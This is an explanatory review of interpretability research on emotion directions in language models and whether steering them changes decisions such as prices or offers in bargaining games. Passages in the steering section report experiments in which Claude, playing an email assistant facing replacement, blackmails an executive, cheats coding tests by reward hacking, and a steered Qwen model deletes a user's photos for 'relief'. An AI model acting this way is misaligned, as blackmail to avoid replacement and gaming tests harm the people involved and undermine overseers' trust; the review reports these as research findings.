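The valence result carried over to Gemma. With only 45 emotions to compare, the difference between 0.81 and 0.72 could easily be chance. The arousal figures are almost identical, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it formed a consistent axis only from layer 27 onwards, and only with the full list of emotions. In random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43.

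Much of the map of emotions was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had run. "Afraid" and "scared" had nearly the same direction there, and valence was partly visible. Arousal was the exception, because Gemma's layers produced most of it. Sad stories also contain more funerals and fewer parties, even when the word "sad" is banned. A clear map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model infers what a character feels. The Tylenol test is better evidence because it changes the meaning while keeping nearly all the words the same.

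Hollowell's other checks suggest caution about reading emotions from single tokens. When Hollowell ran the vectors over about 47,000 documents, 90 of the 171 responded most strongly to a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, and the passages around the vectors' peaks were usually emotional. The vectors therefore find emotional text but are poor at identifying the exact word that carries the emotion.

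In Gemma, the vectors did worse on the 12 implicit messages, getting none right in a strict test that required the intended emotion to score highest. Some vectors gave higher scores than others on every message. After Hollowell corrected for this, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of 171 for every message, but Hollowell chose that correction after seeing the strict test fail and doesn't treat the result as a finding. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, where Anthropic's own results were weaker than at the "Assistant" colon. Anyone measuring a buyer's anger should compare a message's anger score with the anger scores of other messages, not with its own sadness score.

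Hollowell's replication shows that another company's model, Gemma, organises emotions in a similar way, and that this doesn't require training as an assistant. Hollowell didn't test causal effects, so the replication can't show whether Gemma's emotion vectors influence its behaviour.

### Steering preferences, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors influence Claude, starting with its preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had Claude choose between every pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583. Activities with a higher reading on the "blissful" vector tended to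 have higher ratings (r = 0.71), while those with a higher reading on the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

The researchers then steered with one vector at a time while the model processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the ones that best predicted Claude's preferences also shifted them the most.

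The steering in this experiment was strong, at half the typical size of an activation, and it was applied to the words describing the activity. It may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the activity, for example by making formatting tables seem delightful, rather than changing the model's mood.

The blackmail experiment is less open to this objection, because the researchers steered the model at a tenth of that strength throughout a longer scenario. Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that a new system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so alert to being tested that it never used blackmail in this scenario.

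| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so blackmail doesn't increase just because the model feels worse in general or because a vector has been added. A small amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount Alex told the whole company about the affair, which left nothing to threaten Kyle with. An experimenter who tried only one strength could have concluded that anger raises blackmail, or that it lowers it, depending on the strength. Experiments that steer a negotiator carry the same risk.

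The researchers found a similar pattern in reward hacking, which means passing a test by a trick that defeats the test's purpose. They gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from suppressing "desperate" to adding it, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

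One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The test lists happened to be evenly spaced sequences, so a formula could give the right totals without adding the numbers. Claude used a shortcut of this kind in 30% of unsteered runs. Steering it slightly toward "desperate" raised this to 100%, and steering it away by the same amount reduced it to zero. In the example given, the reasoning steered toward "desperate" reads as methodical and shows no sign of emotion. Suppressing "calm" had a more visible effect, and Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before it cheated. So the tone of a model's text can be a poor guide to the activity of its emotion vectors.

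These experiments support an intervention claim for preferences, blackmail and reward hacking, and the researchers also report effects on sycophancy. Support for a mediation claim is much weaker. Without steering, versions of the blackmail scenario that produced higher "desperate" readings also produced more blackmail, but there were only six versions, and they could have differed in other ways that made blackmail more likely. The experiments also concern the emotion of Claude's own character. Kyle's emails include a panicked plea to keep the affair secret, but nobody tested whether his panic, as opposed to Alex's desperation, affected what Alex did.

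### Other methods and other models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models recognise emotion in someone else, which is closer to a seller judging how a buyer feels. They used 6,800 descriptions of emotional events. The people who wrote them had reported which of 13 emotions they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, the judgements that give rise to emotions according to one psychological theory. For example, someone whose bicycle gets scratched may feel angry if he blames another person and guilty if he blames himself.

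The researchers asked ten open models from five families to name the emotion in a description, and analysed only the descriptions that each model got right. Probes became more accurate through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, at layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers then used activation patching, copying the output of the attention steps from one description to another. The model's answer switched to the first description's emotion, but only if the copying covered certain middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). In that model, the last token first drew on the emotional words in the description at layer 9. These middle layers seem to collect the emotional information and carry it to the point where the model answers. They weren't critical for a grammatical task with a similar format, so they aren't needed for every task.

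Tak and colleagues also steered Llama 3.2 1B with vectors for the appraisals. Before using each vector, they removed whatever it shared with the others, so that adding "someone else is responsible" wouldn't also add "this is unpleasant". Strengthening "someone else is responsible" led the model to answer "anger" more often, and weakening it led to more "guilt". Strengthening pleasantness produced more joy and pride. However, the model output only a single emotion word, and the researchers caution that appraisals may accompany the model's emotion judgements without causing them. If appraisals do cause them, an experimenter could change whether a model represents an upset customer as blaming the company, which may matter more for a refund than how upset the customer is.

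Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, asked whether the same directions represent emotion across different kinds of text and languages. They began with neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express various emotions. Because the versions differed mainly in emotion, the directions of greatest variation should mostly reflect it. They compared these directions with those from eight sets of human-written text, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays.

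The directions matched well, with an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 (where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated) across the Llama, OLMo and Ministral models tested, and little difference between English and the other languages. Yet probes identified the right emotion only about 39% to 47% of the time, which is better than chance. The average direction for anger can be much the same in Hindi and English even when individual angry messages are hard to classify. Such errors matter less in a study that averages over thousands of conversations than they do for a company that wants to know whether one particular customer is furious.

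Their main axes also differed from Anthropic's. The first looked like valence, but they interpreted the next two as control and the tendency to approach or avoid something. Arousal came fourth at best. Together with Hollowell's results, this suggests that valence is a fairly consistent feature of these maps, while the other axes vary with the model, the list of emotions and the text.

Reichman and colleagues describe emotion as spread throughout the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, about three-quarters of the units in each layer could distinguish a given basic emotion from the others with high accuracy. Tak and colleagues identified only a handful of middle layers, but they used patching, which picks out only the places that affect the model's answer. Those may be far fewer, because a unit can carry information about anger that nothing later in the model uses.

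The team also trained a small add-on network to change which emotion the model identifies in a passage while preserving the rest of the passage's meaning. For English text, it raised the share of passages that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with the chosen emotion from 9% to 83% on average. The share reached 99% for sadness but 58% for anger. Because the training directly rewarded those labels, the high figures show that it is possible to alter how the model reads emotion, but they are weaker evidence of how it normally does so.

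None of these methods fully solves the problem of texts that differ in more than emotion. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, compare more closely matched texts to study jealousy. For each factor, such as whether a peer outperforms the main character, they wrote instructions for 200 pairs of short scenarios, each pair meant to differ only in that factor. They also made a vector for the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, which should have nothing to do with jealousy. If it predicted jealousy as well as the vectors for the other factors did, the method would be finding patterns in noise. After testing eight open models, they conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of how far ahead the other person is and how much the character cares about that area of life. A similar study of complaints could pair an angry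 complaint with a neutral one that contains the same facts and the same demand, and use the delivery day as the unrelated factor.

Researchers can also find a related direction without using any emotional text. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They computed vectors from the model's activations on good and bad outcomes. Steering the model toward the bad outcome made it refuse requests more often and report less confidence in its answers. Steering had the same effects on copies of the model that had never seen the maze. If a direction for things going badly makes a model refuse more often, an unpleasant conversation could in principle make it less willing to concede.

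### Are these "functional emotions"?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", but they suggest reading their results only as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They also list ways in which the representations differ from human emotions. Claude has no heart rate or hormones. It uses the same representations for the assistant, the user and any character in a story, whereas people feel their own emotions from a single point of view. And a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion representations active in Claude change to match the sentence.

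The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think it goes too far to call Claude's emotions even "functional". They argue that emotions have two functions, and that the Anthropic study offers only partial evidence for one of them. Their objection doesn't depend on Claude lacking a body or conscious feeling. Emotions help a person interpret a situation, and Claude's emotion vectors do this to some extent. Emotions also reorganise how the person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They see nothing like this in Claude, where an emotion vector affects the next word much as any other feature of the context would.

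They add that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. Brain activity during fear, for example, varies between people and between occasions. A single, stable fear vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means than a state of fear.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's method averages 1,200 stories about fear and would produce a single vector however much the individual cases varied. Finding out whether Claude's fear is as variable as a person's would require comparing the separate stories with one another.

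The argument about reorganisation is harder to answer. A language model runs the same sequence of layers for every token, so fear can't make it skip some of them to reach a decision sooner. But its attention steps select information based on the activations, so adding a vector could change what they select. The runs with suppressed "calm" did look different in kind, with frantic reasoning and repeated interruptions. But those changes lasted only because the experimenters kept steering. The published results also cover only what Claude wrote and include no measure of whether its attention had narrowed. Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if researchers showed that an emotion representation caused sustained changes in several parts of the processing at once. They point out that a crowd can meet this standard, since a frightened group focuses on the threat and decides faster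 even though it has no single brain.

Williams reaches a similar position by considering valence. The vectors meet some basic conditions for pleasant and unpleasant states. They are internal, come in degrees, have positive and negative ends, and respond without anyone asking the model how it feels. A pleasant state should also make someone seek more of whatever caused it, and an unpleasant one should make them try to end it. Williams finds little evidence of this in the Anthropic study, which steered with individual emotions but not along the valence axis. The vectors could instead be beliefs about emotions, like those of an actor who tracks how much pain his character is in without being hurt.

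Only the narrower claim needs to be true for emotion representations to affect concessions. The choice of description matters more when people use human psychology to predict what a model will do next. For example, a shopkeeper who has been shouted at may stay rattled all afternoon, but a model whose emotion readings follow the current sentence might return to its usual price as soon as the buyer calms down.

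## Does a model represent the other party's emotion separately from its own?

Emotion readings at the start of a reply can mix the buyer's anger with the tone the seller is about to use. If an anger reading rises and the price falls, the explanation depends on whether the model was representing an angry buyer or an angry seller. Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it represents the two parties' emotions separately. The separation depends on who is speaking at that point in the conversation, though, and researchers have found no separate set of emotion directions for Claude's own character.

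### From the user's last words to the start of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that should call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complains that Claude's last response was useless. In another, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers compared emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the message with readings at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings correlated at only r = 0.11. The "loving" reading rose at the colon for all eight messages, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

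Claude then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply, and the researchers averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon predicted this average better (r = 0.87) than readings from the user's message did (r = 0.59), so readings at the colon seem to reflect the tone Claude is about to use. After the complaint, Claude thanked the user for being direct and agreed that he was right to raise the problem, even though the conversation contained no earlier response for him to complain about. The researchers had no calm version of the complaint for comparison, so this example can't show that the user's annoyance caused Claude to agree.

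The three correlations are hard to reconcile. The reading at the colon correlates with the reply at 0.87 and the reading on the user's message at 0.59, so they account for 76% and 35% of the variation in the reply (the squares of the correlations). If the two readings were almost unrelated to each other, as the reported correlation of 0.11 implies, together they would account for all the variation in the reply, which is implausible for real measurements. If 0.87 and 0.59 describe the same data, the correlation between message and colon has to be between about 0.12 and 0.91. The researchers may have calculated the 0.11 from a different selection of emotions, and the user's emotion may carry over into the reply more than that figure suggests.

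The separation may also be weaker in other models. An informal replication on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B found a correlation of 0.63 between the user's emotion and the readings at the start of the reply.

### Present-speaker and other-speaker directions

Comparing two positions in the text doesn't establish whether the model still represents the buyer's anger while the seller is speaking. To investigate this, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and chose an emotion for each of them at random. An excited person might be talking to a melancholy assistant. Since the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could compute four vectors for every emotion. They could group the dialogues by either character's emotion, and take the activations from either character's words. For the bicycle sale, the four combinations would be:

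| | Activations from the buyer's words | Activations from the seller's words |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogues grouped by the buyer's emotion** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Dialogues grouped by the seller's emotion** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The researchers compared these vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were highly similar, so Claude uses much the same direction for an angry person's words as for an angry assistant's. The two other-speaker vectors were also highly similar to each other, but the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal.

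Suppose a model represents the present speaker's anger along (1, 0) and the other speaker's anger along (0, 1). When a calm seller answers a furious buyer, the model's activation might be (1, 6). A present-speaker probe would give a score of 1, and an other-speaker probe would give a score of 6. A researcher who used only the present-speaker probe would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the buyer's anger once the seller began to speak.

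The emotion vectors from short stories are much closer to the present-speaker set, which matters for anyone who reuses them. Across about 6,300 conversations, readings from the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors correlated at 0.65 on average. In a smaller test, agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving", so a study of friendly buyers should probably take its vectors from dialogues.

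Emotions with similar present-speaker vectors tend to have similar other-speaker vectors too. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got nearly the same vectors, including when the dialogue was a story that the Assistant was telling. Claude therefore seems to reuse the same two sets of vectors for any pair of speakers, though the researchers can't rule out that their method missed a separate representation for the Assistant.

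### Does an angry buyer come with a sorry seller?

Some other-speaker vectors resemble present-speaker vectors for a different emotion. The closest matches to other-speaker anger were "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For a frightened counterpart, the closest matches included "valiant" and "vigilant", which suggest protectiveness, but also "paranoid" and "afraid". For a nervous counterpart, they were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an other-speaker direction may include the present speaker's likely reaction as well as the other party's emotion.

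The researchers tested this by steering Claude's reply to the message "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for desperation, Claude begged to be allowed to leave for its son's school and offered to pay. With the other-speaker vector for anger, it apologised and told the user that it understood he was upset. The other-speaker vector for nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." The one for surprise worked less well, making Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership. The researchers picked out only six of the 12 emotions as having clear effects.

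The other-speaker anger vector's overlap with "sorry" and "docile" makes it harder to explain a concession. If a seller steered with this vector lowers its price, it may have conceded because the model represented the buyer as angry, or because the vector also made the seller apologetic and submissive. A useful control would be to remove the vector's components along "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" and steer again. Most of the vector would remain, since "sorry", with a cosine of 0.36, accounts for only about 13% of its squared length.

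The overlap could also come from how Claude wrote the dialogues. Although the researchers chose the two emotions independently, some pairs may have been easier for Claude to write than others. Asked for an angry customer and a cheerful assistant, it might have made the assistant slightly apologetic, and the vector for an angry counterpart would then also have encoded the apology. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but point out that such a bias would still be evidence about the reactions Claude predicts.

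Intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with subdued emotions in the other (r = −0.47), but pleasantness showed no such relationship (r = 0.07). This fits the common practice of answering an agitated person calmly. However, the correlation is between vectors, and the researchers did not test whether the pattern calms real conversations.

### Emotions retrieved when the text needs them

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "locally scoped" because they reflect the current phrase and the next few words. One test used 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" reading started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently linked each emotion to the right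 person and could retrieve it when that person was mentioned again.

Emotional context can also affect the readings on neutral words. In another test, a user says that things in his marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. During the party description, the readings in the early layers were almost identical across the two versions, but those in the late layers still differed. At the colon before the reply, the "happy" reading was much higher when the marriage was going well.

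A seller model's representation of the buyer's anger may change in strength several times within one reply. It could be weak while the seller describes the new tyres and stronger at "I understand that you're frustrated". The anger might influence the price more if the seller names the price right after that sentence than if it does so after the sentence about tyres. Nobody has tested this, but varying the order would be easy.

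The researchers trained their separate probe for a character's underlying emotion on five kinds of text. Each text began with a preamble giving the character one of 15 emotions, and the five kinds differed in what the character did next. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time on the held-out test examples.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
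| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Oddly, the probe was more accurate when characters hid their emotion than when they expressed it, possibly because of how the researchers made the texts. In four of the conditions, Claude wrote the character's words with the emotion already specified, so it could have left hints. For the neutral topics, the researchers added new preambles to existing unemotional dialogues, which couldn't contain such hints, and accuracy fell by about half. Even the remaining accuracy may not reflect a lasting state, because the preamble named the emotion and the model could retrieve it from there.

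The probe also failed on ordinary documents, so Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if Claude keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record is either too complex for a simple probe to detect or stored in information that attention can retrieve from earlier tokens.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that probes could still detect the user's initial emotion in a model's activations hundreds of tokens into its reply. But a probe could infer that emotion from the reply's wording, such as the sympathetic words in a reply to a grieving user. The model could also retrieve the emotion repeatedly from the original message. To test whether anything persists beyond the wording, researchers could give the model an angry message and a neutral one, make it continue from an identical reply after each, and check whether the probe can still tell the two apart.

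### Emotions that a character withholds

A polite seller might be calm or hiding irritation. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this difference using dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one emotion but the character displays another. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion for the third time but tells a coworker that the successful candidate is a good fit. The researchers used 15 emotions, which gave 210 pairings of a real emotion with a different displayed one, and 100 dialogues for each pairing.

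The researchers call the resulting vectors "emotion deflection" vectors because they did not behave like representations of a hidden feeling. The anger vector responded most when someone in an infuriating situation said things like "I am not angry". Steering with the fear vector made a character who owed $30,000 to a violent man say he wasn't afraid of anything. The deflection vectors have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, and about 80% of their length remains after removing nearly everything they share with the full set of story vectors.

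The anger-deflection vector was active in Claude's replies to nine hostile messages, such as one calling it completely useless, while the ordinary anger vector was not. The deflection vector was not active when users described an injustice to someone else. A courteous reply to an insulting buyer may therefore involve a representation of unexpressed anger that an ordinary anger probe would not detect. But the deflection vector was also active after some very positive messages, and the researchers can't explain why. Steering with deflection vectors had little effect on blackmail, so there is no evidence yet that they would affect a negotiated price.

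### Insulting the model and suffering in front of it

An angry buyer often attacks the seller, while a distressed one describes his own troubles. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in *The Pain Axis* that models represent these situations differently. They computed a "pain" direction for each of 25 open models from five families by comparing sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with control sentences. Some of the control sentences described fear, anger or disgust without pain.

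They then took readings on 420 short conversations, just before the model replied. In some, the user harmed the model by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In others, the user was suffering, for example from grief, abuse or a broken arm. The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average over all the conversations.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
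|---|---|---|---|
| User harms the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

In all 25 models, the pain reading was higher when the model was harmed than when the user was suffering. Fear and negative emotion rose in both cases, and slightly more when the user was suffering. A buyer who insults the seller would therefore be hard to distinguish from one who has just lost his job using a general probe for unpleasant emotion, even if the model treats them very differently.

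The wording of the insults can't explain the whole difference. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". For the angry insults, the average pain reading fell from +0.58 to +0.12, while the negative emotion reading fell only from +0.79 to +0.68. A study of complaints could use the same method by comparing a customer who is angry at the agent with one who is angry, in nearly the same words, at the courier who lost the parcel.

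It is less clear whose pain the direction represents. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, they got almost the same pattern. Telling the models that they were Marie Curie, a talking teapot or other characters also made little difference. When the insults were lines between two characters in a novel, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its usual size. These results fit a direction that represents harm to whoever speaks next, much like the present-speaker directions in Claude. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the question open, partly because they couldn't tell whether the models had fully taken on the characters.

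A model may represent an attack on the seller without making the seller more generous. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extra training to stop it from simply denying that it had feelings, then steered it with the pain direction. When offered a button that promised relief but deleted the user's photos, the model pressed it in 54.7% of trials, compared with 15.3% for a random direction and none without steering. In a separate experiment, removing the pain direction made no noticeable difference to how 24 of the 25 models answered hostile messages. But those replies had shown little distress to begin with, and the researchers did not measure whether the models conceded anything.

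### What to measure, and at which tokens

To check whether a model represents the buyer's anger, researchers should apply a present-speaker anger vector to the buyer's message, because the buyer is the speaker there. During the seller's reply, the same vector mostly measures the seller's anger. Researchers should track other-speaker anger at that stage, since it is the most likely way for the buyer's emotion to influence the price.

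Averaging over the whole conversation would mix the other party's emotion with the model's own. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the "desperate" reading rose sharply on Kyle's plea to keep his affair secret, and again while Alex was deciding to threaten him.

The colon before the reply is a convenient place to start, but it may come too early, because a model might retrieve the buyer's anger only when it names a price, after several paragraphs of reasoning or a discussion of the tyres. Tak and colleagues found that the signal for a described person's emotion grew stronger over the last five tokens before a small Llama model gave its answer. The equivalent point in a negotiation is the token immediately before the price, because the model predicts the price from its activations there.

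By that point, the seller will usually have written different words to an angry buyer than to a neutral one. Researchers can remove this difference by starting both replies with the same text, such as "The lowest I can go is $", and comparing the readings at the dollar sign. They should also let the model reply freely, because the buyer's anger might lower the price by first leading the model to apologize.

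Asking the model about the buyer's emotion is easier than reading its activations. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a model plays a medical assistant, answers an emotional user, and then rates the user's situation from 1 to 5. But such a rating may only reflect a fresh reading of the text. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested whether small Llama and Qwen models could report emotional states that researchers had added by steering. The models rarely reported any state. In at least 98.7% of trials, they gave the same answer whether the researchers reapplied the steering during the question or left them with only the text, so the added state had almost no influence on their reports. Similarly, a model might call a buyer furious because his message is full of capital letters, regardless of what it represented when it set the price.

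Researchers should also take present-speaker readings for "sorry", "docile" and "afraid" at the same tokens. Suppose two angry messages both raise the other-speaker anger reading, but only the second raises the seller's "sorry" reading. If the price falls only after the second message, the seller's represented remorse is a more likely cause than the buyer's represented anger.

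## Does changing emotion representations change bargaining decisions?

A rise in a model's anger representation just before the price falls is only a correlation, so researchers also have to intervene on the representation. Several teams have steered models with emotion vectors while the models accepted or refused offers, decided how much to trust another player, or priced a coffee mug. The models' decisions usually changed, but it is harder to show that emotion was responsible, because the broadest study found that random vectors changed decisions just as much.

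### Seven games and six emotions

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 23 small models, with at most about four billion parameters each, on seven standard economic games. Two of the games resemble bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split something of value and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who accepts a low offer has conceded. In the trust game, a sender hands over money, the amount grows, and the recipient decides how much to return.

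Models have probably seen the textbook versions of these games in training, so the researchers turned them into stories. They took episodes from the board game Diplomacy and the video game StarCraft II, and had GPT-4.1-mini invent workplace situations. A Diplomacy episode counts as an ultimatum if one player can credibly threaten to capture a position and the other's choice decides whether the threat succeeds, which is quite different from haggling over a price. The researchers collected about 2,300 ultimatum scenarios and 2,100 trust scenarios, but kept only 10 to 12 for each role in the final benchmark.

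The researchers built the emotion vectors from short descriptions of events, written by members of the public and labelled as anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. They kept the descriptions whose emotion other readers mostly agreed on, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them in a uniform style. For each emotion, they compared the activations at the last token of its descriptions with those for the other five emotions. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these contrasts varied most, and used it as the steering vector.

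This last step is riskier than simply subtracting averages. The researchers say they first centred the contrasts on their mean. If that removed the average difference between angry and other texts, the remaining variation would reflect how the angry texts differ from one another, such as whether they concern work or family. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so unless the researchers set it some other way, adding the vector could reduce anger instead of increasing it.

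They added the vector at every token in the middle third of the layers, at four strengths from 0.6 to 1.5, and compared each decision with the one the same model made without steering. They used two measures:

shift = average of |steered decision − neutral decision| ÷ possible range

agreement = average of d × (steered decision − neutral decision) ÷ possible range

Here d is +1 if people feeling that emotion tend to do more of a given behavior, −1 if they tend to do less, and 0 if there is no clear effect. Lin and colleagues set these values from a review of experiments on people, and used psychological theory where there was little evidence.

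Suppose a model responds to 100 offers, and steering it toward anger changes 30 of its decisions. In 25 cases it now rejects an offer it would have accepted, and in 5 it does the reverse. The shift is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30. Since anger makes people reject more offers, the agreement is (25 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0.20.

### Decisions move, but not always because of emotion

The table gives results for six of the models when they answered without reasoning step by step. Each pair of figures shows the shift, then the agreement, both averaged over all six emotions.

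| Model | Ultimatum responder | Trust sender | Trust recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 4B | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.25 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.16 / −0.01 | 0.09 / 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.01 |

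Steering changed more than a third of the first three models' decisions as responders, mostly in the direction expected of people. For negative emotions, that direction is toward rejection, so a model steered this way concedes less. In the bicycle sale, the equivalent is an irritated seller who turns down $150.

It is easy to score well in the ultimatum game, however, because Lin and colleagues expected anger, disgust, fear and sadness all to increase rejection. A vector that made a model refuse more often would get a high score for all four, whatever it represented. The trust game is a better test because they expected happiness to raise the amount sent, and fear and disgust to lower it. Most agreement scores there are close to zero. Llama 3.2 3B is the clearest exception, with about half of its total shift in the expected direction.

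Across the games, happiness and surprise more often led to trust, sharing or cooperation, while anger and disgust more often led to avoidance or punishment. This pattern didn't hold for every model or game. In the escalation game, where players can keep bidding to avoid admitting a loss, several models' choices shifted slightly in the opposite direction from people's.

Lin and colleagues also steered each model with a random vector as a control. When the models reasoned before answering, the random vector shifted decisions more than the emotion vectors did in all 23 models, by a small and oddly constant margin of 0.005 to 0.008. The size of a shift is therefore not evidence that emotion matters, since pushing a small model's activations in almost any direction can change whether it accepts an offer.

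The emotion vectors differ from the random vector only in the direction of the changes they cause. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B had an average shift of 0.227 with the emotion vectors and 0.238 with the random one, but its agreement was 0.074 with the emotion vectors and 0.001 with the random one. No model's average agreement with the random vector was above 0.008. In some models, then, the emotion vectors have an effect that arbitrary interference doesn't, but apparently not in the Gemma models, where average agreement was close to zero with either kind of vector.

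Changing the steering strength is another way to test whether the vector causes the shifts. When the researchers raised the strength from 0.6 to 1.5, Llama 3.2 3B's shift grew from 0.19 to 0.25 and its agreement from 0.05 to 0.09, as one would expect if the vector were responsible. Gemma 3 4B's shift stayed at about 0.23, although a vector with that much effect at the lowest strength should have more at two and a half times the strength. Something else may therefore be producing Gemma's shifts.

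The main results come from models set to always output the most probable next token. To check that the results didn't depend on this setting, the researchers also tested three Qwen2.5 models with some randomness in token selection. Of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength, 256 still showed a statistically significant change, and 71 changed direction between repeats.

In 18 of the 23 models, steering caused larger shifts when the model reasoned first. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning was associated with larger shifts and more emotional words. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias builds up as the model reasons, and they tested a way to reduce the shifts by auditing that reasoning.

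### Does the fear vector represent fear?

Lin and colleagues tested whether the vectors induced the intended emotions. They steered all 88 layers of the Qwen2.5 models, one at a time, and asked the model to choose its current emotion from the six emotions and "neutral". A layer passed if steering there made the intended emotion the most probable choice.

| Steering toward | Layers that passed at strength 1 | At strength 10 | Highest at any strength |
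|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3 | 24 | 29 |
| Anger | 20 | 15 | 29 |
| Sadness | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Disgust | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The best result for fear was at a strength of 40, where 7 of the 88 layers passed. If the model had spread its answers evenly over the seven labels, each label would have come top at about 13 layers. Models may prefer some labels to others, so that isn't a true chance level, but the researchers give no results for unsteered models to compare with. Without that baseline, it is also unclear how much steering contributed to the better figures for anger.

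The strengths in this check go up to 80, far above those in the games. But the games steered about a third of the layers at once (8 to 12 in these models). If the layers' effects added up, a strength of 1 in the games would be roughly comparable to a strength of 10 at a single layer. At a single-layer strength of 10, steering toward fear never made "fear" the top answer.

This failure leaves the label "fear" without support, but it doesn't prove that the vector has nothing to do with fear. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, small models rarely reported emotional states that researchers had added by steering, so a model's answer about its own emotion is a poor test of what a vector does. It is safest to read a result for "fear" in these games as the effect of a vector that researchers computed from texts labelled as fear. A better check would score new descriptions with each vector and test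 whether the fear vector gives frightening events higher scores than infuriating ones.

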